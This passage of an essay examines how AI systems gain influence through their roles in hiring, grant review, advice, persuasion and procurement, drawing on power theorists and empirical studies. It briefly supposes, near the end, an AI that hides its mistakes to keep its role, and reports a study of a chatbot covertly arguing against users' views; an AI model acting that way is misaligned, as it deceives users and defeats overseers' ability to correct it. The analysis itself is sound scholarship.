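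Competition can also limit the influence an AI gains from a role. If a hiring system rejects good candidates, other employers can hire them, and the first employer has a reason to change its supplier. Davidson thinks a similar process could protect culture, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish.

Competition among employers protects a candidate only if they judge her differently. Suppose each of five employers has a 0.3 probability of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, all five reject her with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. If they all use the same system in the same way, that probability is 0.3. Sienicki and Sienicki raise the same concern about essential institutions, whose failures may become correlated if they depend on shared models. An employer also has little reason to correct a mistake about one candidate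 if it fills the job with someone just as good.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on strong competition for another reason, which is that competition forces firms and states to hand over more and more decisions. Davidson doubts that competition is strong enough to disempower the people at the top. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI. If their AI systems were truthful, their leaders could find out where things were heading and would have good reason to agree on limits. But Davidson thinks there is a real danger that such an agreement would leave everyone else with very little influence.

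### The power of firms

Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument involve either misaligned AI or a concentration of power among people. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the humans who own the capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone in a world that had solved the technical problem of alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

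In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual disempowerment*, a critic asks how the shareholders of AI-run companies would lose their purchasing power. One of the paper's co-authors expected AI rights to matter most and the change to start there. An AI system with the right to own property could keep what it earned. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison shows that owning most of the wealth does not guarantee lasting power, but it gives no reason to think that AI systems would gain that power, because the entrepreneurs were people too.

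The objection is persuasive about who is likely to benefit from AI. It does less to weaken the claim that a role makes a system influential, because a firm can own a system without choosing or even knowing most of its effects. The company that sells the restaurant ranking may not know that the cafés near the station always rank near the bottom, so inspectors never visit them. If a new owner bought the company and left the software alone, the inspectors would keep visiting the same kitchens.

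## What studies find when AI scores, ranks and advises

A restaurant ranking affects which kitchens inspectors visit because of its place in the city's procedures. Its leanings, or systematic tendencies in its output, also affect where inspectors go, but a leaning need not be a desire. For example, a ranking based on customer reviews may misjudge cafés near the station because travellers seldom write reviews, even though nothing in the software is for or against those cafés.

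Two tests would help separate these effects. The city could replace the model but keep its role, by telling inspectors to start at the top of a different company's list. If they then visited different kitchens, the first model's leanings had mattered. The city could also keep the original model and change how its ranking is used, perhaps by printing it in an annual report that no inspector has to read. If the visits changed, the ranking's role had mattered. Most of the relevant experiments had other purposes, but several come close to one of these tests.

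### Performative power

When a firm changes its algorithm, the people who use its service may change what they do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed measuring a firm's power by the size of that effect. They wanted something that antitrust authorities could use. The usual way to assess a firm's power starts by defining its market, which is difficult when one website serves viewers, video-makers and advertisers at the same time. Their definition is

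P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z(u, f))]

Performative power is the largest average change in participants' behaviour that the firm could cause. U is the set of participants and F is the set of changes the firm could make. z(u) is what participant u does now, and z(u, f) is what u would do if the firm made change f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, E averages over chance, and the sum covers everyone in U.

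Suppose a video site has four viewers who watch 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes of cookery a day. A new ranking would change these figures to 20, 20, 10 and 40. The changes are 10, 0, 20 and 0 minutes, an average of 7.5. If the site's only other option would change viewing by an average of 5 minutes, its performative power over cookery viewing is the larger figure, 7.5 minutes. Total viewing would fall by only 10 minutes, but the measure averages the size of each change, so one viewer's increase does not offset another's decrease.

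The formula for performative power does not include the firm's wishes, and Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator need not know what the firm is trying to achieve or whether it succeeds. Performative power depends heavily on what participants could do instead. In a simple model, a monopoly can have a lot of it, because people will adapt to the firm's algorithm until the service is no longer worth the trouble. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, both can have none.

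Nobody can test every change a firm might make, but because P is the largest effect, the effect of any single change gives a lower bound on P. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) uses this bound to study Google's search engine. The researchers wrote a browser extension that took about 40 milliseconds to rearrange results at random before the page appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used it for their everyday searches and produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

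The link that Google ranked first among the ordinary results got 43 per cent of clicks when the extension left the page unchanged, and 24 per cent when the extension swapped it with the second. Moving the link down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over clicks on the first result was at least 0.27 for these users. Extending this estimate to a change that affects everyone at once also requires assuming that users do not influence one another, a condition that *Performative Prediction* (2023) states.

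The researchers chose these changes because of a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for demoting rival price-comparison services and giving its own a prominent box. On searches where Google would normally show such a box, the boxes and advertisements, combined with a drop of one place, cut clicks on the first result by 66 per cent.

The researchers' software rearranged Google's results, so in effect the researchers decided the order instead of Google. Whichever link came first still got the most clicks. But Google's original first choice did better in the top place than the links that replaced it, so users were also responding to how well a result suited them. The researchers had contacted the participants themselves, but this weakness is less serious because the Commission reported a similar loss of clicks in Britain when a result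 moved down two places.

### Advice from an AI

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how quickly people stop following a bad adviser. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model, GPT-4.5, and answered those five again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had been unsure about.

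In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95 per cent of them, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80 per cent, and the one that had always been wrong still persuaded 61 per cent. The researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure. In the second experiment, students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference, with rates of 90, 88 and 89 per cent.

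A third experiment, with 420 students, gave the adviser a much harder test: it argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a message stating that the wrong answer was correct. Conversations changed 42 per cent of answers, and bare messages changed 17 per cent. Among students who had conversations and feedback, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67 per cent, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 per cent. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more students, 48 per cent against 38, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

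Comparing messages with conversations comes close to changing the role while keeping the model the same, since both kinds of adviser supported the same answer but only one could argue for it. Feedback is also part of the role, because it depends on how an organisation arranges its work. A foundation that never learns how rejected projects would have turned out is like the students who got no feedback. Its reviewers could follow a poor adviser for years, especially if they trust it from the start, as these students did.

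Professional experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI's suggested ratings. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 cases. The share of correct ratings was lower on those cases than on the others, falling from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. If the 12 cases were no harder than the others, the AI's power over ratings, by Dahl's formula, was about 0.6 for the inexperienced readers and 0.37 for the very experienced ones.

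It is less clear how much people's responses depend on the adviser being an AI. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants sided with a language model 83 per cent of the time and with a human adviser 65 per cent of the time, but the model may have argued better. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies that rule out this explanation. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants were told they were talking to a person. They discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

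Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in arguing with something whose mind they could not change. Many of them thought an AI could not genuinely hold an opinion. If he is right, a system can be more influential because it seems to have no will of its own, which is a problem for the view that power requires a will.

The effect may be limited to conversation. Gaube and colleagues showed physicians medical advice written entirely by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI, in research that *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also recounts. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate whichever label it carried. This is consistent with Tomaino's explanation, because someone reading a written note has nobody to argue with, whether it is labelled as coming from a person or an AI.

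Other studies found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. Only 9 per cent of the public's responses and 3.9 per cent of the cadets' followed incorrect AI advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

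The donation study is a good reason not to measure an adviser's influence by asking people how much they trust it. It also suggests that influence is likely to be greatest when people have little basis for judging the advice. A student who does not know the answer to a physics puzzle has little reason to doubt a confident explanation, whereas most people have some idea of how much they want to give away. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), overreliance on automated systems appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. A grant reviewer with ten minutes per application and no expertise in the subject is probably more like the student than the donor.

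### When disagreeing is costly

People may also follow a recommendation they do not believe, because they expect trouble if they ignore it and turn out to be wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this. Its main example is a judge who must decide whether to jail or release a defendant before trial.

Let a be the cost of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and b the cost of releasing someone who commits a crime. The judge thinks the defendant will commit a crime with probability p, after taking the algorithm's recommendation into account. Release has an expected cost of p × b and jail has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, so the judge should release the defendant as long as

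p ≤ a/(a + b)

Now suppose the judge suffers an extra loss d if a defendant released against the algorithm's advice commits a crime. When the algorithm recommends jail, the judge will release only if p ≤ a/(a + b + d). With a = 1 and b = 3, the original threshold is 1/4. If d = 4, it falls to 1/8. A judge who puts the risk at 0.2 will therefore jail the defendant despite thinking he should go free.

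The judge's estimate already includes the recommendation's information about the defendant, so deferring further to the algorithm adds no information and wastes what the judge learned in the courtroom. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest designing the algorithm to recommend jail less often, or to give no recommendation when it is least certain. In borderline cases, the judge would lose a little information but could use his own judgement without fear of blame.

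Judges may have an institutional reason to follow recommendations, for example if a court audits only those who depart from them. The reason may also be psychological. People tend to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and a recommendation can set the baseline for what counts as a loss. Albright (2023), cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks when setting bail.

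In this model, the algorithm has influence because the judge wants to avoid blame, and it would have the same influence if it had wants of its own. A court could reduce that influence by auditing a random sample of decisions, which would change the algorithm's role without changing the software.

### Language models as evaluators

An AI system's biases determine whom its recommendations help, however much weight its role gives them. One such bias, a model's preference for its own writing, matters more as applicants start to write with the same tools that employers use to judge them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested for this bias using 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was in wide use. Language models wrote alternative versions of each résumé, and models then chose between versions while the researchers controlled for quality.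 The models' measured bias towards their own versions over the human ones ranged from 67 to 82 per cent.

They also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the employer's model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. A one-in-five chance would rise to between about one in four and one in three. People who wrote their own résumés were most disadvantaged in business fields such as sales and accounting.

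The choice of model also affects who benefits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, favoured résumés it had written over those written by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 by 69 per cent, and over those written by OpenAI's GPT-4o by 28 per cent. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 showed no consistent preference between their own résumés and other models'. These models are now old, so the figures may not hold for their successors. Xu and colleagues expect the problem to last wherever models both write and evaluate, such as in academic peer review.

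A model may favour its own writing because whatever leads it to write a sentence also leads it to rate that sentence highly. This is a simpler explanation than loyalty, although the behaviour resembles that of an official who promotes his relatives. Xu and colleagues connect the bias to models' ability to recognise their own text. When they instructed a model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combined its vote with those of smaller models, the bias against human writing fell by between 17 and 63 per cent, whereas an official's loyalty to his family would probably be harder to remove by instruction.

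Some leanings could increase AI's role. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that language models uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring when asked about it, and warns organisations not to rely on a model's opinion when deciding whether to adopt such systems. An employer who relied on that opinion might give AI more influence over hiring, even though the model had no plan to gain any.

These leanings would have little effect on hiring if human recruiters corrected them. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. In each round, the study gave its 528 participants four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The jobs covered 16 occupations, and the résumés of the white and non-white candidates were equally good. The researchers wrote the AI recommendations themselves to control which racial group the supposed system favoured and by how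 much.

People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time, and it made little difference which group was favoured. In some circumstances, the recommendations influenced even people who considered them poor or unimportant. When people took a test of unconscious associations beforehand, they selected candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status 13 per cent more often.

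This experiment nearly keeps the AI's role the same while changing the model. Reversing the system's leaning reversed the outcome, so the leaning clearly mattered. But people who had shown no racial preference of their own adopted whichever one the system showed, which is evidence of how much an AI in an advisory role can pass its leaning on to the people it advises. The 90 per cent figure probably overstates how often recruiters would follow a bad recommendation, because the candidates were equally qualified and nobody had to pass over a better one. Still, many decisions on real shortlists are close, and recruiters have just as little reason to disagree with the system in those cases.

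*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) also provides evidence from real recruitment. It compared lists of candidates from a commercial platform where recruiters could search a database themselves, let an AI match people to jobs, or combine the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer to men and women than the AI's, and more human deliberation led to fairer results. This resembles the second swap, since the AI was similar but its share of the work varied, although recruiters may have chosen different methods for different vacancies.

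Giving an AI more influence can also improve a decision. *Better Together* (2025) describes two hiring experiments in which employers chose finalists either from résumés or with reports from AI-conducted interviews. The finalists chosen with the reports passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often. The researchers think such reports may be especially useful for junior technical jobs, where a résumé reveals little. A recruiter who follows a good report is not necessarily setting judgement aside, because the report may be the best reason for the decision.

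### Errors that institutions share

Competition between employers protects a wrongly rejected candidate only if the employers make different mistakes, and buying AI models from different suppliers may not ensure that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make similar mistakes. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which several different models all rejected some of the same applicants. It also cites research suggesting that training models on human ratings of their answers makes their output more alike.

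Suppose the five employers in the earlier example, who each had a 0.3 probability of wrongly rejecting a good candidate, use five different models whose errors are only partly independent. With probability 0.2, something in the candidate's application, such as a long career break, misleads every model. Otherwise, each model errs independently with probability 0.125. Each employer still rejects her with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, so no employer would notice a difference. The probability that all five reject her falls only from 0.3 with a single supplier to just over 0.2 with five, which is still more than eighty times what it would be with independent errors.

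*Monocultural Biases* finds that shared biases lead to unequal rates of what it calls systemic exclusion, in which every employer rejects the same person. A single firm's audit could easily miss this, since each firm sees only its own rejections.

Philosophers disagree about how bad it would be for a whole field to rely on one algorithm, which might treat people more consistently than a collection of human judges. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines three objections and finds the strongest to be that a single algorithm is informationally worse. In hiring, for example, if one employer takes on a person the others turned down and she does well, the others could learn that their methods missed something. If they all use the same method, nobody hires her, so the mistake stays hidden.

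Shared leanings also make the model swap harder to interpret. If an employer changes suppliers and the same people reach the shortlist, recruiters may be ignoring the system, or the old and new models may favour the same applicants. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoids this difficulty because the researchers made sure that the recommendations differed.

### Deliberate persuasion

Recommendations can have large effects even when the system isn't designed to produce them. A system designed to change people's minds might have much larger effects. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other skilled persuaders. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from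 a fundraising firm.

These experiments kept the persuader's role the same and changed who filled it, so they are good evidence that the abilities of whoever fills it matter. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but they differed from one another, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

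Participants in such experiments have agreed to hear an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied the effect of arguments people had not agreed to hear. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

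A chatbot with a fixed aim argued covertly for eight weeks and shifted opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This comparison nearly holds the model constant while changing its role, although the covert and open arguments may also have differed in content. The result is hard to explain by the strength of the system's aim, because both chatbots had an aim. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

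The reassurance applies less well to advisers inside organisations. A chatbot that aims to discuss taxes has to wait until its user mentions them, but users of a grant-recommendation system consult it before every funding decision. Such a system could affect grants more than the covert chatbot affected politics, even if it had no aim.

### Changing the model and the role together

An AI's effect generally can't be divided into a share that comes from its position and a share that comes from its leanings, because each affects how much the other matters. Suppose the foundation can choose between two advisers. Model A recommends funding 60 per cent of unusual projects and Model B recommends funding 30 per cent. As in the earlier calculation, each of the three committee members follows the recommendation with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a coin. The foundation could also have them vote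 before they see any recommendation, in which case they all toss coins.

| | Members see the recommendation first | Members vote before seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 59% of unusual projects succeed | 50% |
| Model B | 31% | 50% |

When the members see the model's recommendation before voting, replacing Model A with Model B lowers the success rate of unusual projects by 28 percentage points. The replacement has no effect when they vote first. Making the members vote first lowers the success rate by 9 points if the foundation uses Model A, but raises it by 19 points if it uses Model B.

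An experiment that changes only the model or only its role can mislead. For example, a funder might compare two models in a role where nobody reads their recommendations, decide that the choice of supplier doesn't matter, and then give the chosen model a much larger role. It could avoid this mistake by randomly assigning applications to all four combinations of model and role and recording what the committee decides in each.

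## Who holds the power when an AI system sits in a decision

By running an experiment that varied both the model and its role, the foundation could learn how much each affects its grants, but not who has power over the applicants. Hayward and Lukes face a similar question when they discuss why poor and black residents of older American cities struggle to find decent homes.

### Landlords, officials and suburbs

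Lukes's clearest case is a landlord who turns away black tenants. She limits their choices and could do otherwise, so she has power over them and they can hold her responsible. Lukes says the same of a corrupt official who bends the law, and of an honest official whose routine decisions could ease the shortage, even if she has never realized there is a problem.

Hayward replies that Lukes's account leaves out much of what keeps people from finding good homes. During the twentieth century, factories left the cities, and many white middle-class families moved to suburbs with lower taxes and better services. Nobody planned the combined effect, but these moves eroded the cities' tax base just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed homes. Because few people would blame a family for moving to a suburb, Lukes's account does not treat the result of thousands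 of such moves as an effect of power, however badly it harms the people left behind.

Hayward also describes how a deliberate policy can keep having effects after it ends. From the New Deal to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new American homes, and less than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. The officials who ran the programme fit Lukes's account well. By 2008 no government agency discriminated in this way, but the programme had given many white families homes whose value they wanted to protect. Suburbs set their own building rules and spent their taxes on their own residents, so homeowners who were only protecting their property helped keep the old pattern going.

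Even a suburban official who refuses to allow new flats has less freedom than she appears to. She competes with neighbouring suburbs for investment and wealthy residents, and only people who already live in her suburb can vote her out, which excludes those who would move there to rent the flats. Hayward thinks a critic should therefore examine the system of local control as well as the official.

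Lukes reserves the word "power" for agents partly because powerful people like to blame the system. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, sent food, water and a rescue team without waiting for a formal request, even though his governor had pleaded with him to wait. His example suggests that the rules left officials more choice than some of them admitted, although Evans did not have to decide whether to send combat troops into an American city.

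Hayward agrees that talking about structures can help guilty people escape blame, but she thinks talking only about agents has a similar danger. Someone who benefits from the suburbs' privileges could say that nobody has to change the pattern because nobody intended it.

Despite this dispute, Lukes and Hayward both distinguish moral responsibility, which concerns praise and blame, from political responsibility, which also concerns what people must now put right. Lukes holds that officials can be politically responsible, because of their office, for injustices they did nothing to cause. Hayward adopts the philosopher Iris Young's view that everyone who contributes to an unjust pattern shares responsibility for changing it, even if none of them is at fault.

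Marin (2024) explains in *Structural Responsibility* that Young thought each person bears this responsibility individually but can fulfil it only by joining others in public action. Marin argues that Young overlooked how people can disrupt a structure from their own positions within it, by refusing to act as it requires. A member of the foundation's committee, for instance, could refuse to approve a list of rejections that nobody had read.

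### When the system itself might have power

Hayward and Lukes discuss people, institutions and the rules that constrain them. Lazar asks whether a computing system can have power of its own. In his view, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. A system that only applies rules somebody programmed may be just a tool, and then the power belongs to the people who put it in place. A system that learned how to decide, and works too fast and on too large a scale for its designers and users to control, may have power itself. Lazar thinks conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of systems with power. He does not mean that they are conscious or morally responsible, because he thinks power requires a different kind of agency.

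Suppose the foundation now receives 6,000 applications a year. An AI evaluator selects 300 for the committee to read, and the foundation rejects the other 5,700. The foundation can switch the evaluator off at any time. But checking a rejection properly takes two hours, so checking all of them would take 11,400 hours, which is a year's full-time work for nearly seven people. The evaluator has a substantial effect on applicants, so it meets Lazar's first condition.

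The off switch may not give the foundation effective control. If being able to dismiss someone were enough for control, a minister's private secretary would have no power over what the minister reads, and hardly any employee would have power over the public. Effective control over a rejection seems to require that someone could find a mistake and correct it in time. Checking 100 rejections at random would show roughly how often the evaluator goes wrong, but it would not help the other 5,600 applicants that year.

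However, the foundation chose this arrangement and could hire more reviewers. It therefore keeps its power over how applications are handled, even though it does not control which applicants the evaluator turns down. Lukes would hold the foundation responsible for what it fails to check.

The hardest condition for an AI system to meet is that it could have done otherwise. A classifier could have scored a text differently only if someone had trained it differently, and in that sense a thermostat could also have turned on the heating at a different temperature. Making the scores partly random would not meet the condition, because a coin can land either way without choosing. Lukes sets the same condition for power and says that agents who cannot act otherwise merely transmit the dictates of the structures that constrain them.

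When people say that a human official could have done otherwise, they usually mean that she could have considered a reason to act differently and acted on it. A language model that revised its score after a good objection but kept it after a bad one would come closer to this than a classifier does. Lazar's condition is hard to apply without deciding whether that is close enough.

If it is not, a system that could not have done otherwise may make rejections that nobody controls. Lazar would say that the applicant has suffered the effects of a structure. He restricts power to agents because he thinks other concepts can describe how structures affect people's prospects, but only the concept of power describes the relation between someone who controls and someone who is controlled. Hayward would say that power still limits the applicant's options, because people made the arrangement and could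 change it.

### Three versions of the evaluator

The foundation's evaluator might have no preferences and score applications only by their statistical similarity to past ones. Or it might have a stable leaning that its developer never chose, such as giving low scores to applicants who admit uncertainty about their results. Applicants might also discover that leaning and tailor their applications to it. The table shows who has power over the outcome in each case, assuming the leaning is not a preference.

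| Evaluator | Outcome | Will-based account | Positional account | Lukes's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no preferences | One application fails | The foundation | The AI | The foundation |
| Has a leaning nobody chose | Cautious applicants lose out | Nobody, until someone who can change it finds out | The AI | The developer and the foundation |
| Has a leaning applicants write for | Applicants hide their doubts | The developer and the foundation | The AI | The developer and the foundation |

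On a purely positional account, the AI always holds the power, because holding power requires only occupying the position. A theorist who thinks power requires the ability to choose would give the same answers as Lukes. Hayward would say that power operates in every row, even if it has no identifiable holder.

When the evaluator has no preferences, the foundation has power over the rejections on the will-based account, because if its director wanted a particular application read, somebody would read it. The foundation can therefore rescue any one of the 5,700 rejected applications, although it cannot check them all and does not know which ones deserve rescuing. This power is real, and a director could abuse it to help a friend, but it is of little use to an applicant the director has never heard of. The developer would also have power over the rejections if it could change the model after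 selling it.

An AI's unchosen leaning looks more like a preference if the AI finds new ways to reach the same result when one way is blocked. Suppose the foundation removes every sentence about uncertainty before the evaluator reads an application. A statistical bias might partly survive, because cautious applicants also tend to use other words that the evaluator scores low. But if the evaluator then started writing discouraging summaries of the same projects for the committee, a will-based theorist would have some reason to say that it wanted to hold those projects back and had power over the outcome. The bias that Xu and colleagues found in models that judge résumés can be explained without supposing that the models wanted anything.

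If the leaning is only a bias, its discovery changes who has power under the will-based account. A developer that knows about the leaning and can remove it can get either result, so it has power over how cautious applicants fare. Lukes would hold the developer responsible even before the discovery, as long as ordinary testing would have revealed the problem. Similarly, his honest official is powerful even though she does not see the housing shortage as something she could remedy.

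The developer's power also extends further than the foundation's. Lazar discusses Northpointe, whose program COMPAS predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Before such software existed, he argues, nobody could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do it by choosing one understanding of fairness over another. Similarly, the foundation can stop using a biased evaluator, but only the developer can correct it for every funder that uses it.

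Once applicants write for the evaluator, it affects even those who succeed. With 300 places for 6,000 applications, an average applicant has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the committee. Suppose one applicant doubles her chance to 1 in 10 by deleting every mention of uncertainty. If all the others do the same, everyone's chance returns to 1 in 20, and the committee has to choose among 300 proposals that conceal their risks. Nobody can safely stop, because a candid applicant would fall behind. This resembles Hayward's suburbs, where people reasonably pursuing their own interests maintain a pattern that none of them chose.

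The applicants also resemble the godfather's henchmen, who do what they think he wants. But by Abizadeh's tests, the evaluator has elicitory power only if it favours confident writing in some sense beyond scoring it highly. Otherwise the case is closer to what he calls structure power, which belongs to social structures and not to any agent within them.

If a consultant starts a false rumour that the evaluator marks down expressions of doubt, and the applicants believe it, they will hide their doubts, and retraining the model will not change what they write. They are responding to the evaluator's role and to their ignorance of how it works, so the consultant may have more power over their writing than the developer does.

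### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would take charge of public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes his promise to make tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the state's information agency, AKSHI, created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

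Part of the case for an AI minister is that an official with no desires cannot be bribed, which treats corruption as a matter of what the official wants. A briber can still approach whoever trains the system, supplies its data or writes the rules it applies. The president seems to have recognised that a person must answer for Diella, since Article 3 of the decree gives Rama direct responsibility for it, according to the Tirana Times.

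Diella has so far had very little to do with tenders, as far as anyone outside the government can tell. In February 2026 it was technically still a chatbot, and *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

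The public broadcaster still called Diella a minister on 17 November 2026, in Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), a report on the government's new model of centralised procurement. In a speech published by MIA, the government's information service, as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said Albania was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. Under his plan, Diella will supervise how officials draft technical specifications, calculate spending limits, and examine and evaluate bids. It will also give access to a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers. According to the accompanying summary, humans will still make the decisions. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet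 publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

Diella therefore holds an office but, on the public evidence, does not yet substantially affect bidders, so it fails Lazar's first condition. The foundation's classifier, by contrast, can end an applicant's chances even though it has no title.

The planned system could have considerable power even if people make every final decision. Suppose a town needs a refuse lorry, and the specification requires a turning circle that only one manufacturer can offer. Officials may compare the bids fairly, but only that manufacturer can win. If officials came to accept Diella's specifications without checking them, the people who configured Diella would have power over suppliers they never met. On a positional account, Diella would have power over those suppliers too.

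Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and that nobody had been indicted by August. The case is therefore not evidence that anyone has tampered with Diella. But if the accusations are true, they show why it matters who runs an AI minister, even one that cannot itself be bribed.

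### Changing the system or changing its place

Someone who wants to protect the foundation's applicants can try to change what the evaluator tends to do, such as by retraining it, or change its place in the decision. Lazar's account of legitimate power gives reasons to do both. He asks whether power serves justified ends, whether those who exercise it follow proper procedures, and whether they have the authority to exercise it. Retraining an evaluator to be fairer mainly addresses the first question. Lazar thinks developers who focus on making models safe or aligned tend to neglect procedure and authority.

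Lazar's example is contact-tracing software during the COVID-19 pandemic. Google and Apple decided that phones would protect users' privacy through a decentralised system, which could not support manual contact tracing. The companies may have struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but Lazar argues that public health authorities in democracies should have made that choice, instead of two companies making it for everyone.

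Retraining is still much better than appeals at correcting large numbers of mistakes. Suppose that 2 per cent of the 5,700 rejected applications, or 114, deserved to reach the committee. Retraining that halved the error rate would rescue 57 of them, including some from people who never suspected a mistake. If the foundation allowed appeals instead, perhaps one in ten of the 114 applicants would appeal and half of those would succeed, rescuing five or six.

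Appeals can also reveal a leaning that nobody knew about, whereas retraining requires someone to identify the problem first. And they let applicants challenge the evaluator without relying on the developer's goodwill. If applicants had no such protection, republican theorists would regard even a very fair evaluator as uncomfortably like a kindly master.

If applicants write for the evaluator, retraining it may only teach them to write differently. The foundation could reduce the incentive to guess what the evaluator rewards by filling a third of the committee's 300 places by lot. This would let through some weaker applications, but also some candid ones.

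The committee's right to override the evaluator achieves little if members nearly always defer to it, as the earlier calculation showed. Members also need time to read rejected applications and a reason to disagree. Because models from different suppliers often make the same errors, a second opinion from a person who has not seen the score may be more useful than three additional models.

Lazar's procedural standards include review and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct. The threat of dismissal can make a careless clerk more careful, but it has no effect on a classifier. It may influence the developer, which could lose a customer. An AI system that could plan, and had a goal that depended on keeping its role, might respond to the threat by hiding its mistakes. Whether the foundation can safely rely on removal therefore depends partly on how the system is disposed to act, and partly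 on whether people can do the evaluator's work once it is gone.

### Laws about uses and laws about developers

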